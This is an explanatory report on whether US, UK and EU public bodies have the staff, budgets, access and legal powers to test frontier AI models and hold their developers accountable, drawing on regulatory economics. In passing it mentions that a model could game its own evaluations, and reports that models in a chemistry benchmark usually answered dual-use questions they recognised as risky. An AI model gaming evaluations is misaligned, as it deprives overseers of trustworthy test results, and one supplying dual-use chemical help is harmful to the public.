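# Technical capacity of public regulators and public accountability of AI firms

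## What technical capacity and public accountability mean, and who is involved

A few private companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. These companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 the United States, Britain and the European Union have set up offices to test or supervise such models, and legislators have begun to write laws for the firms that develop them. How much this oversight can achieve depends on whether public bodies have the people, money, access and authority to assess advanced AI systems, and whether the firms owe the public any duties that someone can enforce.

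Technical capacity is a public body's ability to assess AI systems for itself. Public accountability is a firm's obligation to explain its conduct to a public body or court that can judge it and impose consequences. Either can exist without the other. Suppose a law requires a developer to file a safety report before releasing a model, but nobody at the agency can tell whether the tests were rigorous enough to find the dangers they were meant to detect. Or suppose skilled engineers at a government laboratory discover that a model gives usable help with making a chemical weapon, and they tell the developer. The developer can still release the model on schedule, because no law obliges it or any official to act on the finding.

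Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed AI policy documents from the EU, the US and China and linked regulators' technical capacity to firms' accountability through deterrence. Officials who do not understand how developers work will struggle to detect violations or scrutinise firms' claims. Better understanding makes the threat of detection more credible, which gives firms more reason to comply.

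### The five parts of capacity

Capacity consists of skilled people, money and computing power, access to models, legal authority, and independence.

Governments need skilled people for more than running tests. Reuel and colleagues list three jobs: setting priorities, turning those priorities into requirements that someone can verify, and enforcing the requirements. Their cautionary example comes from aviation. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully grasp the risks of MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software therefore landed in a low-risk category and escaped closer scrutiny. (Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed, so missing expertise is only part of that story.)

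A regulator needs money to pay its staff and to pay for computing power, since testing a model means running it, often many thousands of times and on expensive chips. A regulator that is short of staff can hire or borrow expertise from private firms, though this makes it somewhat dependent on them.

Evaluators can have different degrees of access to a model. An evaluator who can only type questions into the public version learns how the finished product answers. To learn what the model could do without its safeguards, the evaluator needs a version with them removed. Answering other questions requires access to the model's internal parameters or the developer's records. Reuel and colleagues point out that outsiders without this deeper "white-box" access have few ways of learning what a model's training data contained.

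Legal authority is the power to demand information, give orders or impose penalties. A body without this authority cannot insist on access, so it depends on what developers offer, which they can withdraw.

Independence means freedom to choose what to test and to report the results without pressure from industry or politicians. Pressure from industry can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the firms it oversees. Reuel and colleagues see this risk in technical standards, because the organisations that write them rely mostly on contributors from the industry. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, covers concerns about political pressure on the US government's testing centre, where officials were reporting informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre might alter or mute its findings,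 while others thought that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money.

A public body can have some of these five things without the others. The US centre has evaluators and access to models but no authority over the firms, while a state attorney general has authority but might not employ any machine-learning engineers. The European Commission gained broad powers over developers in August 2026, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the think tank Pour Demain that the planned staff and budget look inadequate for using them.

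### Four questions about accountability

A firm is accountable when it must answer for particular conduct to someone who has the information to judge its answer and can impose a sanction if the answer is unsatisfactory. If any of these elements is missing, only something weaker remains, such as publicity or goodwill. Shareholders also hold a firm to account for returns, and customers for service, but public accountability concerns what the firm owes to everyone else.

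Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a developer answers to the European Commission. If its model poses what lawmakers call systemic risk, which they presume once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, the developer must evaluate the model, deliberately attack it to find weaknesses, and report serious incidents. The Commission can request documents and obtain access to the model. It can also require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

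Federal arrangements in the United States look very different. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It is reasonably clear whom a participating firm would talk to, but much less clear which models those talks would cover. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the August draft covered only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it defined neither of those terms clearly. The government would learn only what firms volunteer, and a firm that ignored the framework would break no law. Outsiders also cannot check how well participants follow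 the framework, because the White House finalised the text in August but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

ABC News offers American car safety as a contrast. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards. A single agency therefore has both the capacity to find dangers and the authority to act on them.

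### Evaluations, safety frameworks and audits

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the private firm Scale AI published in October 2026 under a partnership with the US testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how it works. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same procedure could make a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested the capability of roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally right about 50 percent of the time, while the best was right about 67 percent of the time. Scale's research lead was more surprised by the result on safeguards, which was that models usually answered a question even when they recognised it as potentially dual-use.

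The same project is a small example of a government borrowing technical capacity from a company. Government officials chose chemistry as the subject and contributed their knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed its skill in building tests, which it also supplies to the private sector. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely distributed ones, which inflates their scores. A secret test can still be a poor one. Reuel and colleagues reported in 2024 that many risks had no evaluation yet, and that for others researchers were unsure whether the existing tests measured what they were supposed to.

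Pre-release testing is the evaluation of a model before it reaches the public, while the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back. The US centre does this under agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, alongside renegotiated versions of its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements allow testing before and after release. Testers with early access can try to persuade a developer to make changes, but they have no power to delay a release.

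A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two of the best known. The developer writes the framework and can normally change it, so how much it binds the firm depends on whether anyone outside can hold the firm to it.

In a third-party audit, an organisation that is neither the firm nor the government examines the firm's systems or controls. The auditor may test a model, or may only check whether staff followed the steps in the firm's own safety framework. When Reuel and colleagues wrote, there was no settled view of what an AI audit should cover or how to certify auditors, and few organisations could carry out audits.

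### The public bodies

CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain (UK AISI) are testing institutes. They evaluate models but cannot issue orders or fines. The EU AI Office and the attorneys general of the US states are regulators in the broad sense of public bodies with legal power to demand information, give orders or seek penalties.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025 (date inferred from ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained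 that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre's role also changed. It would now be industry's main point of contact in the government, make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assess foreign AI systems. It would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, which is an odd task for a body whose value lies in neutral measurement.

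The second renaming seems to have been mostly cosmetic. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By 12 October Reuters was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the tasks of 2025 in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

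Trump's order of June 2026 probably matters more for CAISI's position. It put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process to measure their cyber capabilities. CAISI's parent institute is only consulted in that process. The White House also specified that the order's section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. CAISI cannot block a release or compel a developer to hand over a model.

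Britain founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Reuel and colleagues describe its original job as building evidence on the risks of advanced AI by evaluating models, doing basic safety research and exchanging information with others. UK AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's, but its legal position is similar, since it too relies on developers' agreement to test their models.

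The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the AI Act came into force. OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) describes it as the sole authority for supervising providers of general-purpose AI models across the EU. Unlike the two testing institutes, it has enforcement powers, but these are recent. Developers' duties started to apply in 2025, a year before the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines, which it has been able to do since 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Like CAISI, the Office also helps to promote the industry it examines, and its work includes helping to coordinate the EU's network of "AI Factories".

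State attorneys general are the chief legal officers of the American states, and voters elect most of them. They have long enforced consumer-protection law. They can demand documents from a company and sue it, and a judge then decides on orders and penalties. Some newer AI laws also rely on them for enforcement. For example, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under California's 2025 law on frontier developers. Their work covers far more than AI and has never included testing models.

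### What kinds of evidence exist

In 2024 Reuel and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how well prepared governments were to govern AI. Several kinds of evidence have appeared since, each supporting limited conclusions. Headcounts and budgets measure an office's resources but are a poor guide to its skill. Regulators' reports of their own expertise are a closer measure of skill, but they are self-assessments. Published evaluations are good evidence of what testers were able to find, but they don't show whether anyone acted on the findings. Statutes set out what firms must do, but checking whether firms comply requires enforcement records, which are still sparse because many of the laws are new. Decades of results from older industries such as aviation and finance show that inspectors and auditors have real effects, but these may not transfer to AI, where the product changes within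 months and the firms often know far more about it than anyone in government.

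## Why regulators may fall behind and firms may take too little care

A developer knows what data it trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on the firm's own tests, but officials mostly don't. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and many theories of why regulation falls short start from it. Other theories try to explain why a firm that fully understands the risks might still spend too little on reducing them.

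### What regulators don't know

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, acknowledges that companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and security. Companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they have released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that the information gap between firms and regulators is far wider for systems that a firm uses only in-house, for example to write code for its next model. When a firm sells a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, whether or not the firm cooperates, but none of this happens with an in-house system. Regulators then need information to oversee the firm but can only compel that information through oversight. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by keeping inspectors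 on site with real-time monitoring data.

A regulator can sometimes work around what it doesn't know. In 1986 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied a government dealing with a monopoly whose costs it did not know. *Popular information*, on the Nobel Prize website, describes their solution, which was to let the firm choose from a designed set of contracts. A firm that knows it can produce cheaply will take a fixed price, because it keeps whatever it saves. A high-cost firm will prefer a contract that reimburses more of its spending. The regulator can then infer from the choice which kind of firm it is dealing with. It is hard to see how to copy this for AI safety, because the method relies on the regulator eventually seeing the firm's actual costs. Regulators have no comparable measure of risk, and a reckless developer may look just like a careful one for years.

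Disclosure would help only if officials could understand it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses the scholars Collins and Evans's distinction between the expertise needed to talk credibly with specialists and the expertise needed to do their work. AI governance currently relies on the first kind, which becomes less adequate as models become more capable, especially if a model can game its own evaluations.

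Some facts are also unknown to everyone, even the developer. The *International AI Safety Report* found that developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and that tests before release often fail to predict what happens in real use. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, because a firm could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. But it also concedes that benchmark results are difficult to translate into a level of risk. Disclosure laws and hiring will not solve that problem without better science.

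### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulators also have a problem of timing, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, businesses, habits and political interests have grown up around the technology, and control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

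The *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Models improve from month to month, while major laws take years. Early rules may turn out useless or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence could leave society exposed. Rules can also become outdated quickly. Thresholds like the EU's count the computation used to train a model, but developers have since learned to improve performance by using more computation when the model runs.

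Societies have managed to control some technologies, which would be impossible if the dilemma were literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Flying has become steadily safer, and nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of the dilemma, has done far less harm than many people expected in the 1970s. Regulators of both industries had to work with poor knowledge because the systems were complex and serious accidents were rare. Strong control made up for this. Technically competent organisations ran the systems, engineers built in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle.

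The same article puts AI among the hard cases, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, because a single name covers a loose collection of capabilities and uses. Rules that target the name can easily miss the danger. For instance, researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. Frontier models look like a mixed case. Only a handful of firms train them, which makes control easier, but many of the harms depend on what millions of users do, and AI has no consensus on safety comparable to aviation's.

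Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, which include keeping alternatives open and preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma but neglect these remedies. For AI, the remedies seem to favour offering a model through a service that the developer can shut off over publishing its weights (learned parameters), which nobody can recall once others have copied them. But being able to reverse a decision helps only if someone notices the mistake, and Collingridge worried that technical experts tend to serve the large organisations that commission their work.

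### Capture

The economist George Stigler made the much broader claim in *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Firms can use the state's coercive power to gain subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products and price controls. They often prefer limits on competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts new rivals who share it. Voters would probably reject such favours if asked directly, but a vote on every issue would be far too expensive, so they leave the decisions to representatives with wide discretion, whom an industry with a lot at stake can try to influence.

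Stigler's evidence included the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell for decades, even though freight grew greatly and more than 5,000 applications for new licences arrived each year.

The most careful test in the article concerns limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. Stigler compared the American states and found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where railroads ran longer hauls (and so competed less with trucks), and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The results support a milder conclusion than Stigler's slogan, because truckers did not acquire these limits. Railroads wanted them, farmers resisted them, and the public's interest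 in protecting its roads seems to have mattered too.

Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now identify it with the idea. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a less absolute version of the idea from Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's model. A rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to exit. Similarly, leading AI developers might welcome testing rules that newcomers could not afford, even if the rules did some good.

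A shortage of expertise makes regulatory capture more likely. Mark Calabria argues in ProMarket that special interests have the most influence when an issue is so complex that regulators depend on the industry to explain it. In-house experts should therefore make an agency more independent, although many of the people qualified to assess frontier models have worked for the developers or might want to in the future. But Reiss (2012) argues that close relationships with the industry can give an agency better information and improve compliance. CAISI and UK AISI can hardly avoid such relationships, since they see unreleased models only when developers agree.

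### Harm that the firm will never pay for

Even a firm that understands its risks may take too little care, because much of the harm would fall on other people. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the developer may lose nothing from the harm to the victim. Economists call this an external harm. The standard legal remedy is liability. A firm that has to pay for the damage has a reason to weigh that damage against the cost of preventing it.

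Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out when liability fails. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so it treats any larger liability as if it were equal to its assets. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. In the model, a firm that takes care costing *x* faces a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does damage *L*. The best level of care for society minimises

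*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

A firm that owns only *y*, and cares only about its average outcome, minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

When *y* is smaller than *L*, each extra dollar of care benefits the firm less than it benefits society, so the firm spends too little on care. It may also take on a dangerous activity that it would avoid if it faced the full loss.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and that its developer could halve this chance by spending $1 billion a year. Expected harm would fall by $2.5 billion a year, so the spending is well worth it for society. But a developer with $50 billion of assets can lose at most $50 billion. Its own expected loss would fall by only $0.25 billion a year, so it declines to spend the money.

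This result depends on the developer's wealth. A firm with more than $200 billion to lose would pay for the precaution out of self-interest. Wealth here means everything the owners would lose in a bankruptcy, including the market value of future profits, so the richest developers may well exceed that threshold for a harm of this size. But the illustration also assumes that victims always win in court. If they could prove the developer's responsibility only half the time, the developer's gain from the precaution would drop to $0.125 billion. Difficulty proving responsibility is a realistic worry, since the *International AI Safety Report* notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that developers, application builders and users share responsibility for them.

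Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it was careless. Taking proper care removes the firm's liability entirely, instead of only making an accident less likely. In the illustration, the precaution would save the developer its whole expected liability of $0.5 billion, but that is still less than the precaution costs. A court would also have to decide what proper care means for a frontier model, and judges may be no better able to do that than regulators.

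Insurance could help by making firms pay every year for the risk of a remote catastrophe. But a firm with few assets has little reason to buy it, because much of the premium would cover losses that the firm would never have paid. Legislators can make insurance compulsory. In Shavell's model, this works well if insurers can observe how careful the firm is and price the policy accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured firm has nothing at stake and takes no care. An insurer of frontier models would therefore need much of the technical capacity that a regulator needs. Legislators could instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may undesirably keep out some firms with low assets.

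Direct safety rules avoid some of these difficulties because a firm must follow them regardless of its assets. But as Shavell noted in 1986, their value depends on the regulator's ability to devise good ones.

### Detection and penalties

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, object that economists have often treated an injurer who cannot pay and an injurer whom nobody catches as the same problem. Being caught matters for safety rules as well as for lawsuits. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, modelled breaking the law as a choice like any other. People offend if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources, so a higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment should reduce offences. Spending more on enforcement makes offences easier to discover. For a firm that cares only about its average financial outcome,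 compliance pays if

chance of detection × penalty > money saved by breaking the rule.

In a second example with invented numbers, a firm with a yearly turnover of $50 billion can save $100 million by skipping safety tests that the law requires. If the fine is 3 percent of turnover, or $1.5 billion, the firm complies only when the chance of detection is above about 6.7 percent. If the fine is $1 million, the firm still gains $99 million by skipping the tests, even when detection is certain.

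| Chance of detection | Expected cost of a $1 million penalty | Expected cost of a $1.5 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20,000 | $30 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $150 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $1.5 billion |

Only the two expected costs above $100 million would deter the firm. A regulator's technical capacity largely determines the chance of detection, the law sets the penalty, and deterrence depends on the product of the two. Deterrence therefore stays weak if the agency has better inspectors but the penalty is trivial, or if the fine is huge but the agency catches only one offender in fifty.

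The judgment-proof problem limits how far legislators can make up for poor detection with enormous fines. If the firm has $50 billion of assets, no fine can deter it once the chance of detection falls below 0.2 percent. Becker also reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, though he admitted that none of the prominent theories explained why.

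"Detection" in this formula has to include everything that must happen before a firm pays. Suppose inspectors notice 30 percent of violations and can prove half of those, and the agency head brings a case in 40 percent of the proven ones. The overall chance of detection is then 6 percent, just too low to deter the firm. If inspectors noticed twice as many violations, the chance would rise to 12 percent, which is enough. But if the agency head never brought cases, the chance would be zero however many violations inspectors noticed.

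### Reasons to doubt that regulators need more expertise

Firms have some reasons to be careful that don't depend on regulators. Customers can leave, insurers can raise premiums, and rivals can take advantage of a scandal. Kwon and Casper accept that companies often make meaningful improvements when problems with a released system become public. This pressure probably works best when the customer is the person harmed and can tell which product was responsible. It is weaker when the victims are strangers, and it largely disappears for in-house systems. It also doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, since a firm bankrupted by a catastrophe has no reputation left to protect. Competition can also make firms less careful, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

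Poorly informed regulation may also do more harm than none. Reuel and colleagues, who want governments to hire more technical experts, warn that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval rules could fail to make products safe while burdening research and protecting large firms from competition. Calabria, in ProMarket, similarly stresses that policymakers often do not know the correct policy, even when industry has not captured them. This is a serious objection to detailed technical requirements, which can write a bad test into law. It seems less serious for a simple duty to report incidents, which costs relatively little and gives regulators information they lack. It is also a reason for agencies to acquire expertise before writing ambitious rules, rather than a reason to leave them as they are.

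Regulators may lack legal powers and political support more than expertise. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), published by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, quotes the researcher Alex Engler, who says many agencies lack the technical ability to audit AI systems and three legal powers: to make firms keep their data and models, to subpoena them, and to set rules for their use. The aviation and nuclear cases suggest that political support matters too.

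Experts will not necessarily favour stricter rules. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes, executives of the AI company Norm Ai, argue that agencies with more technologists on staff would grow more comfortable changing their rules to accommodate AI. They have an interest in that outcome, but they could be right, because someone who understands a technology well may find that a feared risk is small.

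### What evidence would tell these views apart

If ignorance is the main obstacle, skilled government testers with good access should find serious problems that developers had missed or kept quiet, and officials should then act on them. If testers find such problems but officials don't act, the main obstacle is more likely to be a lack of authority or political will. Stigler's theory would gain support if the costs of new AI rules fell mostly on newcomers, and if agencies kept siding with established developers even after hiring their own experts.

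Shavell's model implies that, among firms doing equally dangerous work, those with less to lose take less care. If concern for reputation is enough to make firms careful, we should expect them to fix faults after bad publicity even where no law applies, and to be about as careful with in-house systems as with released ones. Becker's model implies that more frequent inspections will improve compliance where penalties are large but barely affect it where they are trivial.

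Researchers cannot test any of this by counting AI catastrophes, because even in the first illustration a careless developer would usually go decades without one. They have to use indirect measures such as near misses, safety spending and inspection results, or study older industries with longer records.

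## Staffing, budgets and regulators' own reports of their expertise

Outsiders can count a regulator's staff and money, though they cannot observe its technical capacity directly. Published figures for the same office often conflict, usually because they measure different things.

### CAISI's budget

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for research and measurement on AI. The accompanying instructions, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, let NIST spend "up to" $10 million of this through CAISI, which is less than a fifth of the total. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money, describes the same split. Some of the rest pays for related work in NIST's other laboratories.

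The $10 million for CAISI matched what it received in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, even though the Commerce Department gave it a longer list of tasks in 2025.

The higher figure of $15 million includes a loan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts $10 million that CAISI borrowed from the government's Technology Modernization Fund and spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, or $5 million a year. The loan had a narrower purpose than CAISI's general work. It was for tools and methods to evaluate models, and for helping federal agencies adopt AI securely.

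$15 million is a fair figure for 2026, but it is probably out of date, because the loan period ended in September and a loan normally has to be repaid. In June a House committee considered an amendment that dealt with "reimbursement of loans", but its sponsor withdrew it. In November ABC News put CAISI's funding at $10 million a year.

These sums would not employ many people. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and $10 million for about 29, with nothing left for computing power. Other agencies can lend staff, so the actual headcount could be somewhat higher.

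### The request for $27 million

President Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's funding by about $16 million, to $27 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, breaks down the increase. About $11 million would go to evaluating American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats, and another $5 million to researching frontier models and publishing the evaluations. The request would also fund 34 new AI posts at NIST. If most of them went to CAISI, its staff could nearly double.

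The administration sent Congress this request in April. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Part of the requested money was therefore for something the administration no longer allowed.

NIST's budget office gives a slightly different total. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) told NIST's advisers that CAISI would grow from $11 million to $28 million. NIST's AI funding as a whole would rise by $17 million, including a routine adjustment of just under $1 million to the existing budget. The slides seem to have counted the whole increase as CAISI's, which probably explains the extra million.

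The same request would expand CAISI but cut total funding for NIST, its parent institute, from $1,847 million to $854 million. Much of that cut comes from dropping one-off projects that members of Congress had added and closing a programme for small manufacturers. But core laboratory funding would also fall, from $844 million to $729 million, including $19 million less for biotechnology and biomanufacturing. CAISI's remit covers biological weapons, so it may lose some help from NIST colleagues even as it hires.

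As of early December 2026, Congress had not granted the $27 million. The House committee's version of the spending bill gives NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the president requested. The NIST slides give only this total for all the laboratories. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the senators' version as the product of "limited resources". Agencies are meanwhile running on a stopgap law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, which expires on 11 December. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported in November that negotiators had not settled funding levels for the year.

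Stopgap laws usually hold agencies near the previous year's spending. CAISI has therefore probably started the fiscal year with less money than it had the year before, because the loan has run out and the increase hasn't arrived. NIST, its parent agency, could have covered some of the gap. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can reallocate roughly 70 percent of the account that funds the laboratories, so CAISI's small budget partly reflects priorities inside the Commerce Department.

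### How much larger the British institute is

Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News says about eight times. The ratios differ mainly because the two outlets use different figures for CAISI's budget. Transformer uses $15 million, which implies a UK AISI budget of a little under $90 million. ABC News leaves out the loan and uses $10 million, which implies about $80 million.

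Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. Combined with the funding gap, this means it has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee. It could spend the extra money on pay, computing power or outside research.

Neither institute has any enforcement staff, since neither has legal powers over developers.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is much larger than CAISI by reported headcount. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that the Office employed more than 140 people. More than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, where most staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

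A Commission official gave Soares slightly different numbers at the end of July. The Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 on safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The safety team had either lost a few people or been counted differently.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaigning organisation that wants firm enforcement, told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement". Touzet was probably counting only the regulation and compliance team, which is almost exactly that size. This seems too narrow, because if the Office investigates whether a developer tested its model properly, the safety team's engineers will have to judge the tests. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined figure of 71 people for the two teams, which is a better estimate of how many could work on enforcing the rules for advanced models. It is an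 upper limit, because some of them spend their time on other parts of the AI Act.

The Commission has proposed 38 more employees for the new enforcement tasks, but the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 additional contract positions to open across the two teams during 2027, which would bring them to around 110 people if nobody left.

The AI Office's workload is growing too. It was supposed to oversee a few model developers, but amendments to the AI Act also made it responsible for AI systems whose supplier built the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. These include some of the most widely used AI products in Europe.

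The Office gets outside help from the EU's cybersecurity agency and from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can warn it about dangerous models and carry out evaluations for it. It has also opened complaint channels for the public, companies that build on others' models, and whistleblowers at AI firms. A good whistleblower's information might save a small team months of work. But according to Lawfare, very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so the panel cannot simply replace employees.

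### How many people would be enough

There are at least three published estimates of what a capable public body would need. IFP estimated the cost of each of CAISI's tasks. Lawfare reports a recommendation for the EU from the think tank Pour Demain. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 conference paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, extrapolates from other dangerous industries.

| Estimate | What it covers | Enough | Level in 2026 |
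|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited version | CAISI | $26 million a year | $10 million to $15 million |
| IFP, full version | CAISI | $84 million a year | $10 million to $15 million |
| Pour Demain, as reported by Lawfare | EU supervision of general-purpose models | At least 160 staff by 2030 | At most 71 staff |
| Stein and colleagues | A public body auditing an industry the size of America's in 2024 | Hundreds of auditing staff | CAISI could afford roughly 30 to 40 |

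The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Commerce Secretary's announcement of CAISI's new role gave the centre a set of tasks. IFP estimated how many people each task needed and multiplied by the cost of an employee. In the full version, bringing AI expertise into government would cost $3.5 million a year, developing evaluations and standards $24.6 million, and monitoring the field and running evaluations $13.7 million. Publishing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry would cost another $10.2 million.

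These four items add up to $52 million. IFP then added managers and support staff, 10 percent for other overheads, and a further 10 percent for contracts and 8 percent for computing power, for a total of up to $84 million. Those percentages imply that the full version would employ around 185 people and spend a little under $6 million a year on computing.

The limited version would run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the gravest risks, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. It would have little capacity to guide intelligence agencies or work with industry on responding to incidents. The president's request would pay for something close to this version. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed a marked increase in the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

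IFP's $84 million estimate warrants some caution. IFP consulted people at leading evaluation organisations, who would naturally think that evaluation deserves more money. It also checked its staffing estimate against peers such as UK AISI, so the fact that its total is very close to UK AISI's budget is only weak confirmation.

The estimate is probably too low because IFP assumes that CAISI could build most of its tests early and then use them for many years without major updates, freeing engineers for other work. That seems optimistic, given how quickly models improve and learn the tests in circulation. Building tests is already the largest item in the estimate, and it may never shrink much.

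A government that cared only about finding dangers could spend less than $84 million, because some of that money would go to promoting American standards abroad and helping industry to coordinate. IFP also expects other agencies to share the work on weapons-related tests, and sees little need for CAISI to duplicate the general capability tests that companies already do well. But none of the money is for enforcement, so a regulator would also need lawyers and investigators.

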